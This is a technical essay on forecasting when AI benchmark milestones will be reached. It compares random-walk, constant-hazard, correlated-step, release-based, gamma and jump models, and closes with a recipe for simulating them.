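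An inverse Gaussian can fit any median and 90th percentile as long as the 90th percentile is less than about 29 times as far off as the median. Almost any pair of dates that a forecaster is likely to give will therefore fit, so the fit is hardly evidence that the forecaster was thinking of a random walk. A third percentile provides a test. With the values above, the model's probability of arrival is 10% within 6.1 months and only 0.2% within three. If the same forecaster gives a 10% chance within three months, no combination of drift and volatility can match all three percentiles. The forecaster may expect a sudden breakthrough or may be unsure what the drift is. The scorer should then use the stated percentiles instead of the model's curve.

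### Updating before the deadline

Since the walk has no memory, updating a forecast means starting the calculation again. The points still to go replace b, the time left replaces T, and how the level got to where it is doesn't matter. Six months into the running example, with AI still short of the target, the probability of reaching it in the remaining six months depends heavily on the progress so far:

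| Gain in the first six months | Points to go | Probability by the original deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 11 | 17% |
| 5 points | 9 | 36% |
| 7 points | 7 | 60% |
| 9 points | 5 | 81% |

A gain of seven points is exactly on trend, but the probability still rises from 57% to 60%. The noise is now larger relative to the remaining distance, and a path that ends below the line is more likely to have touched it earlier.

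The original distribution gave AI a 3% chance of reaching the target in the first six months and a 57% chance of reaching it within the year. If the forecaster knows only that AI hasn't reached it after six months, the chance of reaching it by the end of the year becomes (0.569 − 0.033) / (1 − 0.033), or 55%. The probability barely falls because AI was never likely to reach the target in the first half of the year. Knowing the current level changes the forecast far more, as the range from 17% to 81% shows.

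After a large jump, the correct forecast restarts the random walk from the new level. Suppose that seven points remain and a new system gains five of them at once. Restarting with two points to go gives a 41% chance of arrival within the next month. The shortcut of moving the clock forward by 4.3 months, the time drift alone would take to gain five points, gives only 25%. That figure is too low because 4.3 months of ordinary progress could have left the level anywhere within a wide range, while the forecaster knows that it is two points from the line. Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002), in *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes*, examined the same shortcut for faults suddenly stressed by a nearby earthquake. They concluded that the short-term effect can be much stronger than the shortcut's estimate, and that it fades with time.

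### When there is no trend to measure

All of this requires a measurable level and a distance to the target, and some milestones have neither. A mathematical conjecture, for example, is either proved or not, and no score measures how close AI is to proving it.

The simplest model for such cases uses the *hazard*, the rate at which the milestone arrives at a given moment if it hasn't arrived before. A constant hazard means that the next month is always as promising as any other month. With a mean arrival time of m years, the deadline probability is then

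P(T) = 1 − exp(−T/m).

Applied to the running example, with the same mean of one year, it gives a very different curve:

| Deadline | Random walk with drift | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002% | 22% |
| 6 months | 3% | 39% |
| 9 months | 26% | 53% |
| 12 months | 57% | 63% |
| 18 months | 91% | 78% |
| 24 months | 99% | 86% |

The constant-hazard model gives the higher probability for deadlines up to about 13 months and the lower probability after that. Its median is 8.3 months. The two models agree fairly well near the mean, so a single forecast for about a year ahead provides little evidence about which is right. At three months, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 10,000.

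Delay also affects the two models' forecasts differently. Under a constant hazard, the chance of arrival in the next six months is still 39% after a year without the milestone. Under the random walk it is 79%, because the level is probably close to the line by then. Ellsworth and colleagues show that the hazard of the random walk starts at zero, rises to a peak and then settles at a constant value. In the example, the average remaining wait for a long-overdue milestone settles at about three months, unless the delay has convinced the forecaster that the drift was lower than 14 points.

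Earthquakes provide a real-world test of the two models, because strain builds up on a fault much as capability builds up towards a target. Ellsworth and colleagues looked at 147 intervals between well-dated earthquakes and found none shorter than a quarter of the mean for its fault. With a constant hazard, 22% of the intervals, or about 32, should be that short. The constant-hazard model therefore poorly describes earthquakes that recur in the same place, and a forecaster who used it would badly overstate the risk soon after a large one. *Fault based recurrence models and occurrence probabilities of large earthquakes* (2025) shows how much the choice of model can matter for faults in the Corinth Rift in Greece. On the Kapareli segment, the random-walk model puts the current hazard at almost zero, while the constant-hazard model keeps it at its long-term average. The random walk gives a considerably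 higher figure than the constant-hazard model on the Psathopyrgos segment.

Even models with a rising hazard can give very different probabilities once an event is late. Ellsworth and colleagues compared several forecasts for the next earthquake at Parkfield, California, after those of 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Nearly all the models gave similar annual probabilities until about 1988, the mean date for the next earthquake, and then quickly diverged. The choice of model should matter just as much for an overdue AI milestone.

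A constant hazard is the better choice when no measured trend exists. Tom Davidson's 2021 model of when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes one. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson first estimates that chance from how long comparable achievements took, such as proofs of notable conjectures, then lowers his estimate with each year without success. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 might be at 1 in 200 after a hundred years without success.

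Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate depended heavily on what counted as a trial. It was 4% when each calendar year was a trial, and 15% when each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system was. The explainer also warns against using the model when one knows what fraction of the progress towards a goal is complete. In the calendar-year version, no benchmark result can raise the estimate, and each further year without AGI lowers it. That is reasonable for someone who has no idea how far away AGI is. But for a milestone 14 points away on a benchmark where scores rise by 14 points a year, the model leaves out the most useful evidence, which is the remaining distance and the rate of progress.

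*Decay Functions*, a blog post about building an automated forecaster, recommends a constant hazard for most questions, calling it the most conservative assumption. It is far from conservative for a milestone with a measured trend, as the 22% at three months shows. The post also suggests reducing the probability in proportion to the time passed, so that half of it remains when half the time is left. This works for small probabilities, since under a constant hazard a forecast of 10% should fall to 5.1% by the halfway point. But a forecast of 63% should fall only to 39%, and the proportional rule would put it at 32%.

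## Estimating the speed and the noise from a short record

In the running example, the drift of 14 points a year and the volatility of 5 points were simply given. A real forecaster has to estimate both from past scores. Suppose that the best score rose by these amounts in the last eight quarters:

1.5, 4.5, 7.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.5 and 4.5 points.

The mean change is 3.5 points a quarter, or 14 a year. To get the volatility, we subtract the mean from each change, square the differences, add them up, divide by seven and take the square root, which gives 2.5 points a quarter. Dividing by seven instead of eight corrects for the changes lying closer to their own mean than to the true drift. Variances add over the four quarters of a year, so the annual volatility is twice as large, 5 points.

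These estimates match the example, but they are very imprecise because they come from only eight changes. The 95% intervals are 5.6 to 22.4 points a year for the drift and 3.3 to 10.2 points for the volatility.

More frequent scores would narrow only the second interval. The changes between scores add up to the last score minus the first, so the drift estimate depends on those two scores alone, as Farmer and Lafond point out. The estimate's standard error is the annual volatility divided by the square root of the record's length in years, so for these two years it is 5/√2, or 3.5 points a year, however often scores are taken.

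### Two sources of forecast error

Let K be the volatility over one period (2.5 points a quarter in the example), m the number of past changes and τ the number of periods ahead. The forecast adds τ times the estimated drift to the current level. Its error is

τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of τ future shocks.

Each shock has variance K², so the future shocks contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes and has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

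error variance = K² (τ + τ²/m).

At short horizons, most of the error variance comes from future shocks. Uncertainty about the drift contributes an equal amount when the horizon τ equals the record length m, so someone who forecasts two years ahead from two years of data has twice the error variance of someone who knows the drift.

The volatility is also an estimate. If the past happened to be calm, the estimate is too small and the forecaster's errors will look unusually large. If the shocks are normal, the error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a *Student t distribution* with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This resembles the normal bell curve but has heavier tails, especially when m is small. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way if the volatility is known, 2.36 if it is estimated from eight changes, and 2.78 if it is estimated from five.

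In the example, the average path is 3.5 points below the target after nine months. If the drift and volatility were known, the chance of being above the target at that point would be 21%. When both are estimated from eight changes, the variance factor rises from 3 to τ + τ²/m = 3 + 9/8 = 4.125, the standard deviation rises from 4.3 to 5.1 points, and the t distribution gives a chance of 26%. The chance of reaching the target at any time in the nine months, even if the path later falls back, is the average of the first-passage formula over the drifts and volatilities that fit the record.

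| Deadline | Above the line, known values | Above the line, estimated | Reached by then, known values | Reached by then, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| 9 months | 21% | 26% | 26% | 31% |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| 18 months | 87% | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| 24 months | 98% | 90% | 99% | 93% |

Allowing for estimation error hardly changes the forecast for a deadline near the trend date. It matters most for forecasts that looked nearly certain. For example, it raises the estimated chance of missing the two-year deadline from 1.5% to 7%.

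Forecasters often leave this error out, sometimes because their software does. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), by Rob Hyndman, reports that intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained only 71% to 87%. It also shows that, for a random walk with drift, the R function `rwf` includes the uncertainty in the drift, while `Arima`, in the same package, leaves it out. In the running example, ignoring the uncertainty in both drift and volatility would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 86% at nine months and 79% at two years.

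### Why a trend line looks more certain

If a new system scores five points above a trend line fitted by regression on time, the line's forecast for next year barely moves, but the random walk's forecast includes all five points.

Epoch AI's published trend for its capabilities index is a regression of this kind. To get a 90% band for the next leading model, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adds the scatter of models around it. A random walk fitted to the same 13 leading models, from September 2024 to June 2026, has a drift of 14.9 points a year and a volatility of 4.6. Starting from the last of these models, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 on 9 June, it gives different bands:

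| Date | 90% band, trend line | 90% band, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | 160.0–168.3 | 161.3–166.1 |
| 12 November 2026 | 164.5–174.1 | 162.8–174.9 |
| 1 January 2027 | 166.2–176.4 | 163.7–178.0 |

After one month, the random walk's band is just over half as wide as the trend line's. By January it is about 40% wider than the trend line's, and the gap keeps growing.

Choosing the wrong model can make the estimated growth rate look far more or less precise than it is. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated series of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% a period. When the series were random walks, fitting a trend line gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51. The standard error was too small because neighbouring points on a random walk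 share most of their past shocks, while the regression treats each one as independent evidence. The opposite mistake overstated the error by a similar factor. When the series scattered around a fixed line, the random-walk method gave a standard error of 0.71, but the true figure was 0.07.

Real data may fit neither model. For British national income since 1870, Clements and Hendry found that the trend line's bands were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts 25 and 50 years ahead, and the trend line did better at 75 and 100 years.

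Resampling the data points doesn't fix the problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits lines to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for reaching a human workday, week, month or year. This resampling treats each model's distance from the line as independent of its neighbours', so shocks still don't accumulate. The ranges also leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, as the paper acknowledges.

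### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the error formula on the costs of 53 technologies. They started with 66, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept those whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line.

They used *hindcasts*, which are forecasts made using only the data available at some past date and then compared with what followed. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five annual changes and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes, so that errors could be compared across technologies as different as milk and transistors.

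The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been if the shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond explain the excess by *autocorrelation*, a tendency for a good year to follow a good year. In their extended model, the noise in one year's change is

v(this year) + θ × v(last year),

where the v's are independent shocks. Averaging the θ estimates for individual technologies gave 0.25, which means a correlation of 0.24 between one year's change and the next. Matching the size of the forecast errors took a θ of 0.63, or a correlation of 0.45. Their tests rejected 0.25 and accepted 0.63. They had picked 0.63 to fit the errors, so some of that success was built in, though one number did have to fit 20 horizons at once. Some of the autocorrelation may also come from the data, since many of the costs are yearly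 averages, and averaging a random walk makes its changes correlated.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) is a follow-up on 51 of these technologies. It shows that, for long horizons and long records, autocorrelation multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). When θ is 0.63, this factor is 1.9, enough to shift deadline probabilities noticeably.

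Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme shocks more common than a bell curve predicts. In simulations, such shocks raised the errors mainly at short horizons, but the observed errors were also too large at long horizons. This is weak evidence against rare big jumps. With windows of five changes, the t distribution already has heavy tails, which could hide some additional tail weight in the data.

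They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. Their fitted line is

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × annual fall in log cost,

and it accounts for 87% of the variation between technologies. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year has a typical volatility of 0.06, and one that falls by 0.5 has a volatility of 0.40. They suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that investors may be trading risk against return.

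Their forecast for solar panels shows how much these corrections can matter. From 33 years of data, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. A plain random walk with those values gives 0.3%. Allowing for the error in the drift raises the chance to 1.3%, and allowing for autocorrelation as well raises it to about 5%.

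### What carries over to AI

The formula itself has nothing to do with costs. It holds for any series with a constant drift and independent shocks, so a forecaster can use τ + τ²/m for AI scores as a matter of arithmetic. Whether AI scores behave like such a series is an empirical question, and Farmer and Lafond's data answer it only by analogy. (Pimpale and colleagues have run hindcasts on AI benchmarks directly.)

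The analogy has several weak points. Unlike technology costs, which can rise, the AI frontier can't get worse. Most of the cost records have one value a year for a decade or more, while the record of leading reasoning models covers less than two years at irregular dates. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals. Farmer and Lafond also chose technologies that had improved over the whole record. Nobody could have known at the start which ones would do so, and the sample leaves out technologies whose progress didn't last.

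I would expect the general lessons to carry over better than the numbers.

 

The ratio of annual volatility to annual drift can be compared across technologies because it doesn't depend on the units of the scale. It is 0.36 in the running example and 0.31 for the leading models on Epoch AI's index. In Farmer and Lafond's data it is 0.48 for transistors, 0.84 for computer memory and 0.99 for DNA sequencing. AI progress has looked steadier than progress in these fast-moving technologies, though over a much shorter time.

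Lafond and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve when the forecaster also knows how much of a product the world will make. The gain was slight, because cumulative production grows so smoothly that it adds little to a time trend. The same may apply to AI forecasts based on training compute, as long as compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

### Long and stale, or short and noisy

A longer window reduces the error in the estimated drift, provided the drift hasn't changed. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of up to 16 changes and found that, for their technologies, the errors kept shrinking as the window grew.

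Old scores can bias the drift estimate if the rate of AI progress has changed. Epoch AI estimates the frontier's rate at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the reasoning models that followed from September 2024. Suppose a forecaster has four years of scores, two at each rate, and a volatility of 5 points. Using all four years gives an expected drift estimate of 10, which is 4 points too low, with a standard error of 2.5, so the typical error is √(4² + 2.5²), or 4.7 points a year. Using only the last two years gives a typical error of 3.5. With this volatility, doubling the window from two years to four reduces the typical error only if the old rate was within 5 points a year of the new one.

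The forecaster also has to recognize the change, which is harder than it looks in hindsight. Ho and colleagues report that their method for detecting accelerations often raised false alarms on synthetic data, so anyone who shortens the window at every alarm will throw away a lot of good data. A better test is whether a shorter window would have predicted later scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves this way, fitting each to early data and checking it against later data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures. A single line did best on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, so the right window may differ from one benchmark to another.

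According to the same report, frequent releases can look like faster progress. Sampling the frontier at fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, avoids counting a busy month several times.

### Borrowing volatility from other series

The forecaster has to estimate drift from the measure being forecast, but can use other series to help estimate volatility. If four benchmarks on a common scale have the same volatility, the forecaster can subtract each benchmark's mean change from its changes, add the squared differences across all four, and divide by the total degrees of freedom to get a pooled variance. With eight changes per benchmark, there are 4 × 7 = 28 degrees of freedom. If the pooled volatility is again 5 points, its 95% interval runs from 4.0 to 6.8, compared with 3.3 to 10.2 for one benchmark.

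This is too optimistic if the benchmarks move together. They probably do, because the same new model often sets the record on several of them. Four benchmarks that always jump at the same time contain little more information than one. Older data from the same measure may be a better source. A forecaster who has dropped the years before a change in drift can still use them to estimate volatility, after subtracting the old mean.

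If the benchmarks progress at different speeds, it makes more sense to borrow the ratio of volatility to drift, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress is noisier. Applying the transistor's ratio of 0.48 to a drift of 14 points gives a volatility of 6.7. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is less useful for METR's time horizons, because a doubling time of 129 days means the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by almost 2 a year, more than twice as fast as the fastest change in their data.

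### Separating measurement error from real fluctuation

A published score is the system's true level plus a measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about two points. Measurement error affects only one score, but a real shock to the level carries into every later score, so a forecaster who mistakes errors for shocks will overestimate the volatility.

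Each change includes the measurement errors in both its starting and ending scores. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of r, they add 2r² to the variance of every change. In the running example, the variance of a quarterly change is 6.25. If r is one point, measurement error accounts for 2 of the 6.25, and the true annual volatility is 4.1 instead of 5. With the drift known, the chance that the published score is above the target after nine months falls from 21% to 18%.

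Measurement error tends to make successive changes negatively correlated, because a score that is too high makes one change too large and the next too small. It also raises the apparent annual volatility as the gaps between scores get shorter, because each gap has the same error but less real progress. Epoch AI's index shows the second effect. Its annual volatility is 4.6 points when measured from one leading model to the next, but only 2.9 when measured at the ends of calendar quarters. The 16-day gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which scored 2.4 points higher, accounts for almost a third of the squared deviations behind the higher figure. The timing of releases could produce the same pattern, and seven quarterly changes are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

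A *local-level model* estimates both kinds of noise together. It assumes that the true level moves by a random step with variance q each period and that each reading adds an independent error with variance r². *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) uses such a model to track an AI agent through reviewers' scores of its interviews, and tests whether q is zero, which would mean the agent hasn't changed. With a drift added, the model includes both earlier approaches as special cases, since the scores scatter around a straight line if q is zero and follow a pure random walk if r is zero. Estimating q and r lets the forecaster use a model between these two extremes. In the example with r at one point, the best estimate of the current level gives about 84% of the weight to the newest score and the rest to the prediction from earlier scores.

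This approach handles only errors that are independent from one score to the next. Nguyen and Fithian found that a different statistical model mainly changes METR's time horizons of between 2 and 30 minutes. Such an error affects every system in that range, so it can be mistaken for a change in drift.

Revisions can also create false changes. Each refit of Epoch AI's index can move old scores by a few points, according to Globaia, which charts the index by laboratory. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI's data listed them at 162.5 and 161.7, though neither model had changed. A forecaster should therefore calculate all past changes from a single version of the index.

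## When progress comes in correlated, discrete or one-way steps

The formula for the deadline probability assumes that each step of progress is independent of the last, that the steps are many and small, and that the level can fall. AI progress could violate all three assumptions without being any faster or slower on average. In the running example, with 14 points to go, a drift of 14 points a year and a volatility of 5, the random walk gives a 26% chance of arrival by nine months, 57% by 12 and 91% by 18. The calculations below keep the drift at 14 and treat it as known, so any change in these figures comes from the assumptions about the steps.

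### When one good quarter follows another

A new training method may raise scores in the quarter when it appears and again in the next, as other developers adopt it. Farmer and Lafond modeled technology costs with correlated steps of this kind. In such a model, each quarter's change includes a new shock v and a share θ of the previous quarter's shock.

Each shock therefore adds (1 + θ)v to the level in the long run, which contributes (1 + θ)² times the variance of v. The variance of a single quarter's change is only (1 + θ²) times the variance of v. A forecaster who scales up from quarterly changes as if they were independent therefore underestimates the long-run variance by the same factor as for technology costs,

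(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

With θ at 0.5, neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.4 and the factor is 1.8, so the volatility rises from 5 points to 5 × √1.8, or 6.7. With that volatility, the first-passage formula gives probabilities of 35% by nine months, 59% by 12 and 86% by 18.

These figures slightly overstate the effect at short horizons, because the last shock before the deadline has no time to return. Over n quarters, the variance is that of one quarter's change multiplied by

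((1 + θ)² n − 2θ) / (1 + θ²).

For four quarters this is 6.4, compared with 4 for independent steps, so the variance grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.8. The correction also applies only to a volatility scaled up from shorter periods. If the forecaster measured the spread of whole years' changes directly, that spread already includes most of the correlation, and applying the factor would count it twice.

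Correlation also means that the most recent quarter's shock helps predict later progress. If that shock was +2 points, another point is still to come, so the effective distance to the line is 13 points instead of 14. This raises the chance of being above the line after a year from 50% to 56%. Under the simple random walk, the same shock would affect the forecast only through the level already reached.

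### When shocks never quite fade

In the model above, quarters that are not neighbours have no correlation. With *long memory*, the correlation fades so slowly that its effects keep building up. The standard model is *fractional Brownian motion*, in which the standard deviation of the total change grows with T^H instead of √T. The exponent H is 0.5 for an ordinary random walk and higher when good periods tend to follow good ones. *Extreme Events for Fractional Brownian Motion with Drift* (Arutkin, Walter and Wiese, 2019) cites estimates of H from 0.6 to 0.8 for stock prices and from 0.72 to 0.87 in hydrology.

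Suppose H is 0.7 and one quarter's change still has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The correlation between quarterly changes is 0.32 for adjacent quarters, 0.12 for those a year apart and 0.08 for those two years apart. After four years, the total change has a standard deviation of 17.4 points, compared with 10 for independent steps and 13.2 for the model with θ = 0.5.

The chance of being above the line is still a bell-curve calculation, and comes to 26% at nine months, 50% at 12 and 79% at 18. The chance of having reached the line by each date is at least as high, but the formula for the difference no longer works, because it assumes the walk starts afresh when it first touches the line, and a process with long memory doesn't. Arutkin and colleagues knew of no earlier exact result for fractional Brownian motion with drift, and derived a first-order correction to the ordinary formula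 that matched their simulations very well. For a forecaster, simulating the process directly is easier.

The effect of long memory depends heavily on the period over which the forecaster measured the noise. If the 5 points is the observed spread of yearly changes, the chance of being above the line is 20% at nine months and 85% at 18 months, almost the same as for the ordinary walk. Long memory causes the most error when someone uses short-term noise to forecast years ahead. Farmer and Lafond considered long memory highly plausible for technology before they looked at their data, but the errors did not grow with the horizon as they would under long memory.

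### When nothing changes between releases

Benchmark scores change when a developer releases a model. Suppose one leading model appears at the end of each quarter and scores on average 3.5 points more than the last, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The score at the end of any quarter has the same distribution as before, but it can no longer reach the threshold and fall back between releases.

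A level that has reached the line can now fall back only if a later model scores lower than an earlier one. With these numbers, 8% of new models score lower. The second term of the first-passage formula now adds half a percentage point at 12 months, down from seven. The probabilities become 21% by nine months, 51% by 12 months and 88% by 18 months.

The cumulative probability of arrival now rises in steps. It stays at 21% from the third release until the day before the fourth, then jumps to 51%. If the fourth release slips from late December to early January, the probability of arrival by 31 December falls by 30 percentage points, though AI progress has hardly changed. A forecaster who gives such a slip a one-in-four chance should forecast about 43%. When a deadline is close to an expected release, the release calendar can easily matter more than the volatility.

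The leading models on Epoch AI's index came out about seven or eight weeks apart on average, somewhat more often than quarterly, so the right figure for such an index probably lies between 51% and the random walk's 57%.

Finance has a standard shortcut for this problem, because some options pay out only if a price is past a barrier at fixed checking times. *Discrete Barrier Approximations* (2023) explains it. When a process first shows up above the line at a check, it is already some way past it, and this excess is the *overshoot*. If the checks are very close together, the average overshoot is

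0.5826 × σ × √δ,

where δ is the time between checks. Moving the line up by this amount lets the continuous formula approximate the discrete case. In the running example the shift is 1.46 points, and the formula then gives 16%, 45% and 86%. The correct figures are 21%, 51% and 88%, so at 12 months the shortcut is about as far below the truth as the uncorrected formula is above it.

The shortcut fails because it ignores drift within each gap. Over a very short gap, noise outweighs drift, so a path that crosses the line between two checks has about an even chance of being below it again at the next one. Over a quarter, the drift of 3.5 points is larger than the noise of 2.5, and a path that crosses halfway through has only a 16% chance of being below the line at the next release. The shortcut therefore removes many arrivals that would have shown up at that release.

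Wong, in *Precise—Then Even More Precise*, derives a finer correction in which the shift depends on drift as well as volatility. Keener (2013), in *Improving Brownian approximations for boundary crossing problems*, gives finer corrections for curved boundaries and for steps that don't follow a bell curve, but proves them only as the number of steps grows large. With four releases before the deadline, calculating the walk release by release is simpler than using an approximation.

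### When the level cannot fall

A random walk can still be the right model for a frontier that never falls, because the frontier may be the running maximum of something that does fall, such as the newest model's score. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, uses this construction for ageing. An observable marker, such as a count of immune cells, goes up and down, and the underlying damage is the marker's running maximum. The marker and its maximum first reach any level at the same moment, so they have the same arrival distribution. If the newest model's score follows a random walk with the drift and volatility of the example, the original 26%, 57% and 91% still apply.

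Underlying progress may instead be one-way, because developers keep the methods that worked and each advance adds to the last. Reaching the threshold by the deadline is then the same as being at or above it at the deadline, so forecasters can calculate the probability from the distribution of the level on that day alone.

The usual one-way model is the *gamma process*, whose change over any period follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. According to van Noortwijk (2009), in *A survey of the application of gamma processes in maintenance*, reliability engineers have used it since 1975 to model deterioration. Paroissin and Rabehasaina (2012), in *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability*, give its arrival distribution. To match a drift of μ and a volatility of σ, the forecaster sets

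shape = (μ²/σ²) × T and scale = σ²/μ,

and P(T) is the probability that a gamma variable with this shape and scale exceeds b. In the example the shape is 7.84T and the scale is 1.79 points. A spreadsheet's gamma function then gives 19% by nine months, 45% by 12 and 89% by 18.

The 12-month figure is below 50%, even though the average level is exactly on the line, because a few unusually large gains pull the average above the median. The forecast is about seven percentage points lower than the random walk's because the level can't reach the line and then fall back, and another five points lower because the gains are skewed.

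If the measure is a percentage score, the process also needs a ceiling. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) adds one by running a gamma process on a transformed scale. In the simplest version, the distance between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their gaps to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the distance from 85% to 95% is ln(15/5), or 1.10. As with the logit, distances near the ceiling depend heavily on the ceiling the forecaster chooses.

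### When a few large jumps do most of the work

Suppose all progress comes from breakthroughs that arrive at random, averaging two a year. Each adds seven points on average, and the sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small breakthroughs are common and very large ones rare. This is a *compound Poisson process*. The average speed is still 14 points a year.

The exponential distribution makes the calculation easy because it has no memory. However far below the line the level is, a jump that clears the line clears it by seven points on average. For the same reason, the number of jumps needed to cover 14 points is one plus a Poisson variable with mean 14/7 = 2. (A Poisson variable counts random events that happen at a constant average rate.) The number of jumps that arrive by the deadline is a Poisson variable with mean 2T. The deadline probability is the chance that enough jumps arrive:

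P(T) = P(Poisson(2T) ≥ 1 + Poisson(2)).

This gives 29% by nine months, 40% by 12 and 59% by 18.

AI needs three jumps on average to reach the target, which takes 18 months, although the trend line crosses the target after 12. The difference is due to overshoot, the amount by which the level exceeds the target when it first passes it. By then the level has risen by 21 points on average, not 14, which takes 18 months at 14 points a year. A smooth process has no overshoot, so its mean arrival is when the trend line crosses the target. Keener gives a general formula for the average overshoot, which for a process that only rises is the mean of the squared step divided by twice the mean step. For a given mean step, more variable steps therefore overshoot more. Even the quarterly releases above overshoot by about 2.5 points, which puts their mean arrival at about 14 months.

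Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show the same effect in a model where AI improves in randomly timed jumps that each multiply capability by a fixed factor. They set the initial average growth rate to the equivalent of doubling every 4.5 months. The first doubling takes 4.5 months on average if each jump doubles capability, but 14.95 months if each jump is tenfold, because larger jumps must be rarer to give the same average growth. They present these numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI.

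Large jumps also raise the volatility, in this example to 14 points. An ordinary random walk with that volatility gives probabilities of 55%, 67% and 81%, so the low probabilities come from the overshoot, not the extra noise. The effect nearly vanishes when the jumps are small. With about 16 jumps a year averaging 0.9 points, the volatility is the original 5 points and the probabilities are 20%, 46% and 88%, almost the same as for the gamma process.

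### The models side by side

| How progress moves | By 9 months | By 12 months | By 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 26% | 57% | 91% |
| Correlated steps (θ = 0.5) | 35% | 59% | 86% |
| Long memory (H = 0.7) | at least 26% | at least 50% | at least 79% |
| Quarterly releases | 21% | 51% | 88% |
| Quarterly releases with correlated steps | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| One-way progress (gamma process) | 19% | 45% | 89% |
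| 16 small jumps a year | 20% | 46% | 88% |
| Two large jumps a year | 29% | 40% | 59% |

All eight models have the same average rate of progress. At 12 months, when the trend line reaches the target, most of the differences between their forecasts come from how easily the level can reach the target and fall back, and from how skewed the gains are. At 18 months, the differences come mainly from how much the shocks accumulate. Correlation between shocks hardly matters at 12 months but lowers the forecast by about five percentage points at 18 months.

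The differences are large enough to affect scores. If AI doesn't reach the milestone within 12 months, the gamma process's forecast of 45% has a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the random walk's forecast of 57%.

The row that combines quarterly releases with correlated steps may be the most realistic for a benchmark. In that row, the two departures cancel each other at nine months but reinforce each other at 18, so a forecaster needs to adjust for both. Few combinations have a formula, but a simulation can handle any of them.

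### A simulation for any process model

1. Write down the rule for one step, including its average, its noise, anything it carries over from earlier steps, and whether it can be negative.
2. Choose the dates at which the level can change. If it changes only at releases, use the release dates, and draw them at random if they are uncertain. If it moves continuously, use short, equal steps.
3. For each path, draw a drift and a volatility from the values that fit the record, so that the result includes estimation error. To reproduce the table above, keep both fixed.
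4. Draw the steps and add them up until the path reaches the line or passes the last deadline. Note the first date at or above the line, and ignore what happens later.
5. Repeat this for 10,000 paths. The deadline probability is the share that reached the line by the deadline. With this many paths, its standard error is at most half a percentage point.
6. Run the program once with an ordinary random walk and check that it gives 26%, 57% and 91%. An error in the code will often show up here.

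On one possible path with quarterly releases and θ at 0.5, the shocks are +1, −2, +3 and +0.5 points, with none carried over from before. The first change is 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 points. The second is 3.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 2, because half of the first shock carries over. The third and fourth are both 5.5. The level goes from 4.5 to 6.5, 12 and 17.5, so it reaches the threshold at the fourth release and overshoots it by 3.5 points.

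In a process with long memory, each step is correlated with all earlier ones. Walter and Wiese (2019), in *Sampling first-passage times of fractional Brownian Motion using adaptive bisections*, start from the Davies–Harte algorithm, which generates a whole series of correlated steps at once and then adds them up. They developed a faster method for paths with very many points, but a forecast with a few dozen steps doesn't need it.

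*First-passage time for PDifMPs* (Desmettre, Khurana and Meddah, 2025) gives a method for simulating when a process that combines smooth movement with jumps first reaches a line. The program draws the time at which the smooth part would reach the line and the time of the next jump. If the smooth part reaches the line first, that is the arrival time. Otherwise, the program draws the path's level just before the jump, given that the path has stayed below the line, and adds the jump. If the path is still below the line, the program repeats these steps from the new level. This works for any distribution of jump sizes, whereas exact formulas exist for only a few.

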